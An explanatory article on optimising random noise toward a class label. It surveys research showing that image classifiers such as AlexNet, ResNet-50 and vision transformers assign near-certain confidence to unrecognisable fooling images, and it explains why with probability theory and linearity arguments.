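# Optimising random noise toward a class label: why a classifier can be certain of a picture that looks nothing like the class

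## What does it mean to optimise noise toward a class?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "bell pepper" or "school bus". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. Engineers adjust the constants in that arithmetic, called weights, using a large collection of labelled photographs. To optimise noise toward a class, a researcher picks a label, fills a picture with random pixel values, and then changes the pixels little by little to raise the network's score for that label. This procedure is called activation maximisation, because it works on any unit inside the network whose response, or activation, can be computed. Researchers adopted it to find out what a network had learned. Any description of it has to distinguish between a high score, a high probability and a typical picture,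 which are easy to confuse.

### Pixels, logits and confidence

A colour picture enters the network as an array of numbers, with a height, a width and three colour channels. Networks for ImageNet, a benchmark with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, commonly take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Each picture is then a point in a space with that many dimensions. Nearly every point in that space is a picture that looks like television static. Natural images fill only a very small part of the space, called the data manifold.

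From the array the network computes one raw score per class, the logit, written $z_c$ for class $c$. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the whole set of logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The value $p_c$ is the network's confidence in class $c$. The probabilities over all the classes add up to one, and the usual list of classes has no entry for "none of these", so the network divides all of the probability among classes such as peppers and buses even when the image is static. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit does not change them.

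### Moving the picture instead of the weights

During training, engineers feed the network a labelled photograph and compute a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns little probability to the correct label. They then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the loss. They adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, leave the photograph unchanged, and repeat the process with more photographs.

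Activation maximisation swaps these roles. The weights stay frozen, and the researcher carries the same derivative calculation one stage further back, to the pixels. The result is the input gradient: for each pixel value, how much a small change to it would raise or lower the chosen score. One backward pass through the network yields all 150,528 of these sensitivities at once. The basic algorithm is then short:

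1. Choose a class $c$ and draw a starting picture $x_0$ with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on the picture and compute the gradient of the logit $z_c$ with respect to the pixels.
3. Add a small multiple of that gradient to the picture.
4. Clip the result, which means moving any pixel value outside the valid range back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the score passes a threshold or a set number of steps runs out.

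In symbols, with $\eta$ for the step size:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}\left(x_t + \eta\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_t}\right)$$

The experimenter chooses the number of steps. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, used 1,000 for all their pictures, which they made from three convolutional networks (the older standard design for vision) and a vision transformer (a newer one).

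In the simplest kind of network, the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels. Its gradient is then the weights themselves, whatever the picture, so each step adds a faint copy of the weights and gradually hides the noise. In a deep network, the gradient depends on the picture, so the loop must recompute it at every step. The climb may also stop at a local peak, a picture that no small change improves although a higher-scoring one exists elsewhere. In both cases, the loop has no term that rewards looking like a photograph or any recognisable object.

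### Where the procedure came from

Researchers used gradient steps to optimise inputs before modern deep learning. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, searched step by step for an input that would bring a network's output as close as possible to a chosen target, and noted that the result depends on the starting point. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, credit an earlier version to Williams and add that infinitely many inputs generally produce the same output. A single optimised picture therefore can't show the full range of inputs that a network assigns to a class.

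The name "activation maximisation" comes from Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They wanted to see what units deep inside a network compute. The obvious method was to look through the dataset for the images that excite a unit most, but then one has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common. So they dropped the restriction to real images and searched among all inputs of a fixed overall size. They started from uniform random pixels, followed the gradient, and after each step rescaled the picture to the average size of the real examples. (Clipping was not part of their recipe. They tried keeping the pixels in range on handwritten digits and got worse results.)

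Erhan and colleagues optimised inputs for hidden units rather than classes, in small networks trained without labels on digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. They were surprised that most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern, and some of the patterns from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits. With patches of only 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because their data were so simple.

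Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the method to ImageNet classifiers. In a classifier each unit of the final layer belongs to a known class, so one knows in advance what the picture ought to show. They maximised

$$z_c(x) - \lambda \lVert x \rVert_2^2$$

where the second part, the L2 penalty, is the sum of the squares of all pixel values times a constant $\lambda$. At each step the penalty shrinks the whole picture slightly toward zero, and a pixel keeps a strong value only if the gradient keeps pushing it there. Zero here stands for the average training image and not for black, because their network had learned from pictures with that average subtracted. They also started from the zero image, not from noise, and added the average back at the end.

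The penalty is a very weak image prior, a constraint that steers the search toward pictures with the structure of natural ones, because it limits contrast but not shape. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) describes the usual result as a mostly grey, often unnatural-looking picture with a few edges and colour patterns at strategic places.

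The same objective is still in use, sometimes for purposes that don't involve looking at the picture. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) applies it to federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data. It uses the logit reached after a fixed number of search steps to estimate how well a model has learned a class. Researchers who do look at the pictures have become more careful about interpreting them. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026), which makes class pictures from a network for tissue images, warns against treating them as faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

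### Raising the score or raising the probability

Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit rather than the confidence, because a class's confidence can rise while its logit stays the same. Suppose a network has three classes and gives a picture logits of 2 for bell pepper, 1 for orange and 0 for bathtub. Its confidence in bell pepper is about 67 per cent. Raising the pepper logit to 8 increases the confidence to 99.9 per cent. Lowering orange to −5 and bathtub to −6 increases it by the same amount, because the gaps between the logits are the same in both cases. But the pepper logit is still 2, so by the network's own score the picture has no more pepper in it than before. A search for high confidence may take either route. When Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising confidence, the results were "not visually prominent", which they took as confirmation.

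That may not be the whole explanation. *Feature Visualization* (2017), a widely read guide to the technique, also reports better pictures from logits, but raises the possibility that the softmax is simply harder to optimise through. The derivative makes this plausible:

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c\left(\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x}\right)$$

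The factor $p_c$ in front makes every step about a thousand times too small if the noise starts with a confidence of one in a thousand. Taking the logarithm of the probability removes the factor without moving the peaks, and *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019), a survey of the field, reports that this works well. If the only problem were that the search lowers the scores of rival classes, taking the logarithm should not help. However, the survey's evidence comes from searches with a strong image prior, and the guide's attempt at a better-behaved version of the softmax objective did no better than raw probabilities. The small steps and the falling rival scores are probably both real problems, but it is unclear how much each contributes.

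Maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, also tends to raise the logit for "impala", another antelope, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that the impala logit can end up higher. A picture can therefore have a very high logit for a class without a high probability, so any claim of near-certainty requires checking the probability separately.

### How this differs from an adversarial example

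The same gradient steps can start from a photograph instead of noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines an adversarial example as a real example plus a small, deliberately worst-case change that makes a model give a wrong answer. Fleuret's lecture notes, *Optimizing inputs*, show a photograph of a Weimaraner dog that a well-known ImageNet network labels "sundial" after a few gradient steps. The change is about 1 per cent of the image's magnitude, and the two versions look alike to a person.

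Here the label is plainly wrong, since the picture still shows a dog. Optimised noise starts from no object and need not stay near its starting point, so it has no true label. Goodfellow and colleagues put such inputs in a "rubbish class", meaning things that a person would put in none of the categories. Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, consider confident answers on them the more severe failure in some respects, because the picture seldom contains anything of the class at any point.

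"Correct" means something different for optimised noise than it does in an ordinary accuracy test. In an accuracy test, a person has labelled the photograph, and the network is correct if it agrees with that person. With optimised noise, the researcher chooses the label before the picture exists, so "correctly classified" means only that the network returns the chosen label. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect classification scores for random-looking inputs. Those scores measure how well the search works and are not evidence that the inputs belong to the class.

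### Three meanings of "prototype"

Montavon and colleagues call the picture the search produces a prototype of the class. The word "prototype" can refer to three different pictures: the one that makes the network most certain of the class, the one that is most probable given the class, or an ordinary good example of the class.

Fleuret uses human height to show the difference between the first two. Suppose a classifier has to guess from height alone whether someone is a man or a woman, and the heights of both groups follow bell curves of equal spread, with the men's centred higher. The taller the person, the more certain the classifier is that they are a man, so it is more certain at three metres than at two, although no man is three metres tall. The most common height among men is near their average, where the classifier is only fairly sure because some women are that tall too.

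In probability notation, with $x$ for the picture and $y$ for the class, the three-metre man maximises $p(y \mid x)$ and the man of average height maximises $p(x \mid y)$. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y)$$

The last term is the same for every picture, so the only difference is $p(x)$, how likely the picture is to occur. A classifier outputs $p(y \mid x)$, and ordinary training doesn't require it to learn $p(x)$. Montavon and colleagues therefore propose adding a separate model of $p(x)$ to the objective, so that the search is for the most probable picture of the class, up to that model's errors.

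Erhan and colleagues had already found the gap in 2009. When they held a unit on in a network that could also generate images, the samples they drew looked like training examples. Maximising the activation of such a unit produced something more like parts of images. They showed that the two methods should agree if the images that go with the unit cluster tightly enough around a single point. Images in real classes seldom do. For example, pictures of dogs include close-ups of faces and whole animals in profile, and one picture cannot represent both.

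Even the most probable picture is not quite typical. If each pixel value is drawn independently from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, the most probable picture is all zeros, a flat grey. Yet with 150,528 values, practically every picture drawn lies about 388 units away from it, because so many small deviations add up. Typical examples of a class have grain, clutter and an odd angle, and the most probable picture may have none of these. People who complain that optimised noise does not look like the class usually have in mind an ordinary good example, with the parts arranged so that they would recognise the thing.

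*Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2018) names two acceptable responses from a classifier when someone pushes noise toward one of its classes. Either its confidence stays low, because the input is far from any natural example, or the noise turns into something that resembles the class. Keeping confidence low is harder than it sounds, because it has to stay low throughout the search, not just at the start. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier that never gave any class more than 50 per cent confidence on plain random noise, but a single gradient step on the noise could still fool it. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had tested ImageNet classifiers this way by 2015 and got neither response.

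## What comes out when the search is unconstrained?

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) report the best-known results of unconstrained search in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They had hoped for recognisable pictures, but most were unrecognisable. The networks still assigned many of these to familiar classes with more than 99 per cent confidence. Researchers now call such a picture a fooling image.

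### Two networks and three searches

Nguyen and colleagues used two networks that others had already trained. LeNet, which classifies handwritten digits, was trained on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. It misclassifies 0.94 per cent of new digits. AlexNet sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its top answer is wrong for 42.6 per cent of new photographs. More accurate networks existed, but AlexNet was widely known, and the researchers thought a better network was unlikely to change the results.

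Two of the three searches used an evolutionary algorithm instead of gradients. This kind of algorithm makes random changes to pictures and keeps the changed versions that score better. The variant used here stores the best picture found so far for every class. At each step it copies a randomly chosen stored picture, alters the copy and runs it through the network. If the copy gets a higher confidence for any class than that class's stored picture, the copy replaces it. One run therefore optimises pictures for all 1,000 classes at once.

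The two evolutionary searches differ in what they randomly change. In the raw-pixel search, each pixel value starts out random and changes independently of its neighbours. In the regular-pattern search, the algorithm alters a small formula that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Because the formula combines functions such as sine waves and bell curves, its pictures tend to have symmetry and repetition. Such formulas can also produce pictures that both people and AlexNet recognise. On a website called PicBreeder, people had already used them to breed pictures of recognisable things by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, and AlexNet's first guess was often related to the name the breeder had given.

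The third search was gradient ascent. Unlike the basic recipe, it raised the confidence rather than the logit, and it started from the mean image, the average of all the training photographs, instead of static. The search added random noise to this image with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range, which is about one step on the usual 256-step scale and too faint to see. The noise served only to break the symmetry of the starting point, but different draws of it led to different final pictures. Of the three searches, only the raw-pixel one began with what looks like television static.

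### How certain the networks became

The raw-pixel evolutionary search took fewer than 50 generations to find pictures that the classifier assigned to each digit with at least 99.99 per cent confidence. The regular-pattern search reached that level in only a few generations. By generation 200, the median confidence was 99.99 per cent for both searches. None of the raw-pixel pictures looked anything like handwriting.

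Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it was trained on so few images. The two searches gave different results on AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, a dataset with about twenty times as many images. After 20,000 generations, the raw-pixel search reached a median confidence of only 21.59 per cent, although it passed 99 per cent for 45 of the 1,000 classes. The regular-pattern search reached a median of 88.11 per cent in 5,000 generations. This is close to AlexNet's confidence on real photographs that it classified correctly. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives a median of 86.7 per cent for those photographs and 60.3 per cent for all the photographs tested, none of which were used in training.

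The figure of 21.59 per cent mostly reflects a short search rather than AlexNet's resistance to static. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original settings, they got a similar median, 25.89 per cent. The median rose to 99.91 per cent when they used a larger population and about six times as many trials per class.

Dogs and cats were the hardest classes for the regular-pattern search. ImageNet has many of both, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations but did not test which is right. The network was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of other things, so it may have learned them better. Or it may split the probability among similar breeds, as it does between the hartebeest and the impala.

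Gradient ascent ran until the classifier's confidence reached 99.99 per cent, a threshold set in advance. It got there quickly, with pictures that were still mostly unrecognisable. The paper shows results for 20 classes and gives no success rate for all 1,000. Adding an L2 penalty like the one Simonyan and colleagues had used made the pictures more recognisable and lowered the average confidence slightly, to 98.6 per cent.

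### What the pictures contain

The raw-pixel pictures look like static. Nguyen and colleagues thought a person who knows the label might make out some feature of the class in a few of them, but nobody would name the class without the label.

The regular patterns often share visible features with the class the network assigns them. On digits, across 50 separate runs, pictures that LeNet labelled 1 tended to have vertical bars, and those it labelled 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. On ImageNet, the picture for "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, the one for "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the one for "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Someone who hears the label can often see why the network gave it. A few pictures, including some for matchsticks, sunglasses and ping-pong balls, do resemble the real thing. Nguyen and colleagues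 made all these judgements by eye, so the line between "unrecognisable" and "recognisable once you know" depends on their impression.

They describe these fragments as discriminative features, patterns that help to tell one class from the others. These features were enough to raise the classifier's confidence, so the pictures did not need the rest of the object. Different runs found different fragments for the same class. Within a run, closely related classes often ended up with similar pictures. Three kinds of lizard shared one design, and three kinds of small, fluffy dog shared another. This is partly because the algorithm copies a picture that works for one lizard and soon produces a slight variation that works for another.

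Many of the patterns repeat the same element. This could be because the formulas produce repetition easily, so Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the pictures through the network again. In many cases the confidence fell slightly, which means the extra copies had been raising the score and the search was more likely to keep them.

From this they concluded that the networks tend to learn small and medium-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. They argue that a network that checked overall structure should give a lower score to a picture with many pairs of fox ears, because no real fox has more than one pair. The test supports a narrower claim, that having too many of the right parts doesn't lower a picture's score much in AlexNet, at least in the pictures they edited. It doesn't show whether arrangement affects the score, because they removed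 parts without rearranging them.

The repetition also appears without their formulas and in networks other than AlexNet. Simonyan and colleagues had already seen repeated fox ears in pictures made by gradient ascent, which has no built-in tendency to repeat patterns. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found highly repetitive patterns in class pictures from ResNet-50, a deeper convolutional network, and from a large vision transformer, even though the methods that made these pictures used image priors.

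### Whether another network gives the same answer

A fooling image might work only because of a quirk in one network. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They then evolved regular patterns on one network in each pair and showed them to the other.

On ImageNet, the second network gave the same label to 64.4 per cent of the pictures. Chance agreement among 1,000 classes would be about 0.1 per cent, so the patterns carry something that both networks learned. On digits the figure was 46.0 per cent, which is less impressive given that chance agreement among ten classes is 10 per cent.

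Both networks gave the same label with at least 99 per cent confidence for only 6.1 per cent of the pictures on ImageNet, compared with 27.3 per cent on digits. When the networks agreed on the label, the one used in the search was more confident in 96.6 per cent of cases on ImageNet and 92.2 per cent on digits. This may be because the search first finds a pattern that many networks associate with the class, then raises the confidence further using details specific to the network it is working on.

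Agreement was even lower between networks of different designs, though still far above chance. AlexNet gave the intended label to 20.7 per cent of the pictures evolved on GoogLeNet, a more accurate ImageNet network, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3 per cent of the pictures evolved on AlexNet.

If part of the effect is specific to one network, a search against several at once should be harder. Nguyen and colleagues evolved pictures to raise the average confidence of three networks. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90 per cent for 231 of the 1,000 classes, which requires at least 70 per cent from each network. The median over all classes was 65.2 per cent, which is harder to interpret because two of the three networks were AlexNet and a close variant of it. A picture that fooled both of them completely and GoogLeNet not at all would average about 67 per cent.

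### Teaching the network to reject them

One possible explanation is that the networks never saw such pictures in training and had no class to put them in. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images to the training set, filled it with regular patterns from their earlier runs, trained a new network on the enlarged set, and then evolved new patterns against that network.

On digits, retraining with a fooling class achieved very little. The first retraining used 6,000 fooling images, as many as there are examples of each digit, and each later round added 1,000 evolved against the latest network. By the time there were fifteen networks, counting the original, the fooling class made up about a quarter of the training set. Twelve of the fourteen retrained networks still gave new fooling images a median confidence above 97 per cent. The other two gave 72.5 and 76.1 per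 cent, but in each case the next network was back above 97. The networks easily learned the fooling images they were trained on and still classified digits as well as before, but each time the search found new patterns that the fooling class didn't cover.

On ImageNet, a single round of retraining lowered median confidence from 88.1 per cent to 11.7 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs. That round used 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many images as an ordinary class has. When the fooling class was of normal size, retraining did not prevent fooling on ImageNet either.

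Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on how easily a network can tell the patterns from its normal data. Smooth, regular patterns look very different from photographs but more like handwritten digits, which are a few simple strokes on a plain background. To check what the retrained ImageNet network had learned, they showed it 70 recognisable pictures from PicBreeder, made with the same kind of formula but bred by people. It put 45 of them in the fooling class, although its training data had included no pictures like them. It had learned to detect a style of drawing, whether or not the drawing shows anything, which explains why it was harder to fool with new patterns in that style. This gives little reason to expect protection against static or images made by gradient ascent, which have a different style.

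Gupta and colleagues later tried the same defence with less success. They added 10,000 training images in a fooling class to each of three ImageNet networks but retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. For regular patterns on AlexNet, the median confidence fell only from 90.8 to 84.0 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues had retrained the whole network, so the results don't conflict. Together they suggest that a useful defence has to change the features as well as how the last layer weighs them. The one exception was ResNet-50, where retraining the last layer cut the median for raw-pixel pictures from 79.5 to 2.6 per cent. But a different search, which changes single pixel values, still reached 99.7 per cent on the same kind of retrained network when it had three times as many attempts as before.

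### Do newer networks still respond this way?

Tests so far support the expectation that better networks would not change the result, though none uses a classifier first released in 2025 or 2026. In December 2025, Gupta and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, using the two evolutionary searches on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from 2020. They also introduced the single-value search, called SPOOF. It starts with a black picture, picks one colour value of one pixel at random, tries a random new value and keeps the change only if the confidence rises. The table gives the median confidence over the 1,000 classes, in per cent.

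| Search | Trials per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 8,000 | 25.89 | 28.67 | 95.08 |
| Raw pixels | 50,000 | 99.91 | 79.51 | 99.49 |
| Regular patterns | 2,000 | 90.81 | 51.62 | 79.48 |
| Regular patterns | 50,000 | 99.15 | 81.82 | 92.41 |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 | 98.02 | 99.61 |

The vision transformer was by far the easiest to fool with raw pixels. Its median confidence reached 95 per cent within 8,000 trials, while the two convolutional networks stayed below 30 per cent. ResNet-50 was the hardest to fool in the longer evolutionary searches, but SPOOF brought it to a median of 98 per cent. SPOOF changed less than 4 per cent of the pixels, so its results are nearly black pictures with scattered coloured dots. Its mean confidence was lower than its median, at about 75 per cent on AlexNet and 80 per cent on ResNet-50, because it did badly on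 a minority of classes. It also worked less well from a canvas of random pixels than from a black or white one.

None of these searches uses gradients. For gradient ascent on recent networks, the clearest evidence comes from CLIP, a family of models released in 2021 that score how well a picture matches a piece of text. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) shows that plain pixel optimisation against CLIP vision transformers gives noise-like patterns. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) used plain gradient steps to make one unrecognisable picture that matched 25 ImageNet labels at once. For almost all of those labels, CLIP gave this picture a higher score than any real photograph of the class in the ImageNet validation set. These scores are similarities, not probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with the confidences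 in the table. They still show that a picture can score highly without looking like the class, even in a model that learned from captions rather than a fixed list of classes.

Researchers who make such pictures to study networks now treat the problem as common knowledge. Zhu and Cangelosi write that plain ascent on pixels typically gives unnatural images that excite the target unit strongly, and they trace this to the input gradient, which often has large components that vary sharply from one pixel to the next. However, all the pictures they show come from constrained searches, so none shows what plain ascent produces. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports similar fine-grained artefacts when a search starts from random images and aims at a concept inside a network, such as "car", rather than a class. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which applies the technique to diffusion models, the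 networks behind many image generators, describes the drift toward fine-grained noise as the central failure that its constraints must prevent.

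## Why is the network certain about a picture unlike its training data?

A classifier's confidence measures how much better one class explains the picture than the other classes do. It can easily reach 99.99 per cent when all the classes explain the picture badly, so it does not show that the picture is an excellent example of the class. This would be true even of a perfect classifier. In real networks, thousands of tiny pixel changes can also add up to a large change in the score, and in many networks confidence keeps growing as the input moves away from the training data.

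### Confidence compares the classes with each other

With the confidence on the left, Bayes' rule reads

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log p(x \mid y) + \log p(y) - \log p(x)$$

Since $p(y)$ is fixed, confidence rises whenever the picture becomes more probable under the class relative to its overall probability, $p(x)$. The picture does not have to be probable under the class. With two equally common classes, A and B, the rule becomes

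$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid A) + p(x \mid B)}$$

If a picture is 9,999 times as probable under class A as under class B, the confidence in A is 99.99 per cent. This is true even if the picture is so strange that it is extremely improbable under both classes.

Consider pictures with only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose values can be any number. In class A the values scatter around (1, 10) and in class B around (−1, 10), in both cases following independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5. So $x_2$ is close to 10 in every real picture, and only $x_1$ distinguishes the classes. For the ideal classifier, the difference between the two logits is

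$$z_A - z_B = \log\frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)} = \frac{(x_1+1)^2-(x_1-1)^2}{2 \times 0.5^2} = 8x_1$$

The terms containing $x_2$ are the same for both classes and cancel. A search for high confidence in A that starts at (0, 0), where the confidence is 50 per cent, therefore increases $x_1$ at every step and leaves $x_2$ unchanged. Confidence reaches 99.99 per cent when $8x_1$ is about 9.2, at $x_1 \approx 1.15$. This value of $x_1$ is typical of class A, but $x_2$ is still 0, which is 20 standard deviations from its average in both classes.

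Most of the gain in confidence comes from making the picture a worse example of B. While $\log p(x \mid A)$ rises by about 2, $\log p(x \mid B)$ falls by about 7. For the picture to become a typical member of A, $\log p(x \mid A)$ would have to rise by roughly another 200. Beyond $x_1 = 1$, the picture becomes less probable under A, but the confidence keeps rising, as it does for Fleuret's three-metre man.

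In real photographs, $x_2$ corresponds to the features that the classes share. Photographs of peppers and of oranges both have soft shadows, smooth surfaces and slightly blurred backgrounds. These features don't help to tell a pepper from an orange, so optimising for confidence does not favour adding them. With 1,000 classes, fewer features are common to all of them, but each rival class counts only in proportion to its current probability. Wheels distinguish a bus from a pepper, but once the only serious rival is a truck, adding wheels raises confidence very little.

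Trained networks may leave out even more than the ideal classifier would. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains that once a few features are enough to classify most training examples confidently, the loss on those examples is nearly flat, so little gradient remains for learning other features. In a set of celebrity photographs with very few blond men, for example, networks trained to detect blond hair typically learn to rely on the person's sex. By the same logic, a network that can identify nearly every fox by its ears gets little gradient for learning about the tail, although the tail would help too. If the network never learns about the tail, the search can't add one to the picture.

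### The patterns that the search adds

The two-pixel example explains why optimised pictures lack most of the object, but not why they contain static. The search in the example changed only $x_1$, and gave it a value that real members of A often have. In a photograph, this would correspond to a clear picture of a distinctive part, such as the stitching on a baseball, with everything else missing. The baseball picture that Nguyen and colleagues evolved is close to this, but their raw-pixel pictures are not. Optimised noise therefore differs from a typical picture both because the search leaves out features that the classes share and because it adds unrecognisable patterns.

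Goodfellow and colleagues offer an explanation of how such patterns can have so much influence. Suppose that a logit is simply a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values, and that the weights have an average size of 0.01, a figure invented for this illustration. Now change every pixel value by 1/255 of the brightness range, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative. Each change adds only about 0.00004 to the logit, but together they add

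$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If the other logits stay the same, this multiplies the odds in favour of the class by more than 360, although each change is too small to see. In general, the logit grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $\epsilon$ is the change per pixel, $m$ the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of inputs. With the same $\epsilon$ and $m$, the logit for a digit image with 784 pixels would grow by only 0.03.

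Random changes of the same size barely move the logit, because their positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same size, a random pattern typically moves the logit by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the coordinated one. This is why one image of static can have little effect on a classifier while another, which looks the same to a person, makes it nearly certain. The search can also change pixels by much more than this calculation assumes, since nothing restricts it to a single brightness step.

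Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a network without hidden layers that distinguishes 3s from 7s. It got 1.6 per cent of the digits wrong. When they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, in the direction that most increased the error, it got 99 per cent wrong. The pattern they added came directly from the signs of the weights, and a person looking at it would not guess that it was related to 3s and 7s.

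"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a very short search for a chosen class on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Each attempt started from random noise and took one gradient step toward the class. Averaged over the ten classes, about three attempts in four gave at least 50 per cent confidence in the chosen class. Airplanes were the hardest, at about one in four. The paper concludes that the regular designs in the pictures of Nguyen and colleagues came from the search method, and that a picture doesn't need such designs to fool a network.

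Linearity accounts for the size of the effect, but what the pattern looks like depends on the weights. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) illustrates this with two classes of artificial images. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class separated them perfectly. Following its gradient from an image of one class led to a real image of the other, and the images halfway between them also looked halfway to people. So a linear classifier can add up many small changes, and following its gradient can still lead to recognisable pictures.

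Weights may look like noise partly because training barely changes some of them. In a linear classifier, every update to the weights is a weighted sum of training pictures. A pattern that is almost absent from those pictures therefore receives almost no correction, and its weights stay close to their random starting values. Natural photographs contain little fine static, so much of the initial random static can remain in the weights. Other unrecognisable patterns may help classify real photographs, and we can't tell from the arithmetic alone how much of each kind a given picture contains.

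There is also evidence against a literal reading of the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks that are linear within small regions of the input space but change slope from one region to the next. If the explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. Instead, they lay in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. The networks are therefore not exactly linear over such distances, but accumulation is still possible because the slope can change many times and still point mostly the same way.

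### Confidence far from the training data

Some networks are confident about random noise even before it is optimised. Goodfellow and colleagues gave a digit classifier 10,000 arrays of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For 98 per cent of the arrays, the classifier assigned more than 50 per cent confidence to some digit, and its confidence on those arrays averaged 93 per cent. A classifier without hidden layers made the same mistake on 60 per cent of the arrays. Replacing the first classifier's softmax with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit allowed it to reject all ten, but it still made the mistake on 68 per cent of the arrays. The lack of a "none of these" option is therefore only part of the problem.

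Nearly half of the first network's mistakes were answers of 5, and none were answers of 8, so reaching a particular class may still take a search. Also, digit images have pixel values between 0 and 1, and about two thirds of the random numbers fall outside that range, so the experiment mostly tested behaviour on inputs that could not be pictures.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that this behaviour is unavoidable in a large family of networks. A ReLU outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs through unchanged. Networks built from ReLUs, weighted sums and pooling divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

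In the proof, all the values of an input $x$ are multiplied by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves the input along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, a straight line that leaves one can't re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ grows. The class whose logit has the highest rate gains a growing lead over the rest, so its softmax confidence approaches 100 per cent.

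The theorem requires that no two classes have identical weights within a region, which is very unlikely in a trained network. It holds for almost every starting input; the exceptions are those for which two classes tie exactly. The more serious restriction is that pixel values must be able to grow without limit. Images have a fixed brightness range, so the theorem does not directly apply to them, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge.

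They therefore tested pictures within the valid range by multiplying random noise until the network reached 99.9 per cent confidence, then clipping the result back to that range. On four datasets, between 98.7 and 99.9 per cent of the clipped pictures still received more than 95 per cent confidence. For CIFAR-10, the median multiplier was 8.1, which pushes nearly nine in ten pixel values to the maximum, so a typical clipped picture was close to white with scattered darker spots. The method does not use gradients or target a particular class.

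The theorem can't be the whole explanation for fooling images. Vision transformers multiply internal activations by one another and rescale them, so they are not piecewise linear and the proof doesn't cover them. Yet the transformer that Gupta and colleagues tested was the easiest of their three networks to fool with raw pixels.

Other kinds of classifier become less certain as the input gets further from the training data. In a radial basis function network, each training example adds an amount to the score that shrinks with the input's distance from that example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero and the probability is spread almost evenly over the classes, as Hein and colleagues proved. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave such a network their random arrays, it made no confident mistakes. But its average confidence on ordinary test digits was only 60.6 per cent, and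 they could not train deeper versions to fit even the training data well. Because its scores shrink with distance, the network is also bad at recognising an object that has moved or changed shape.

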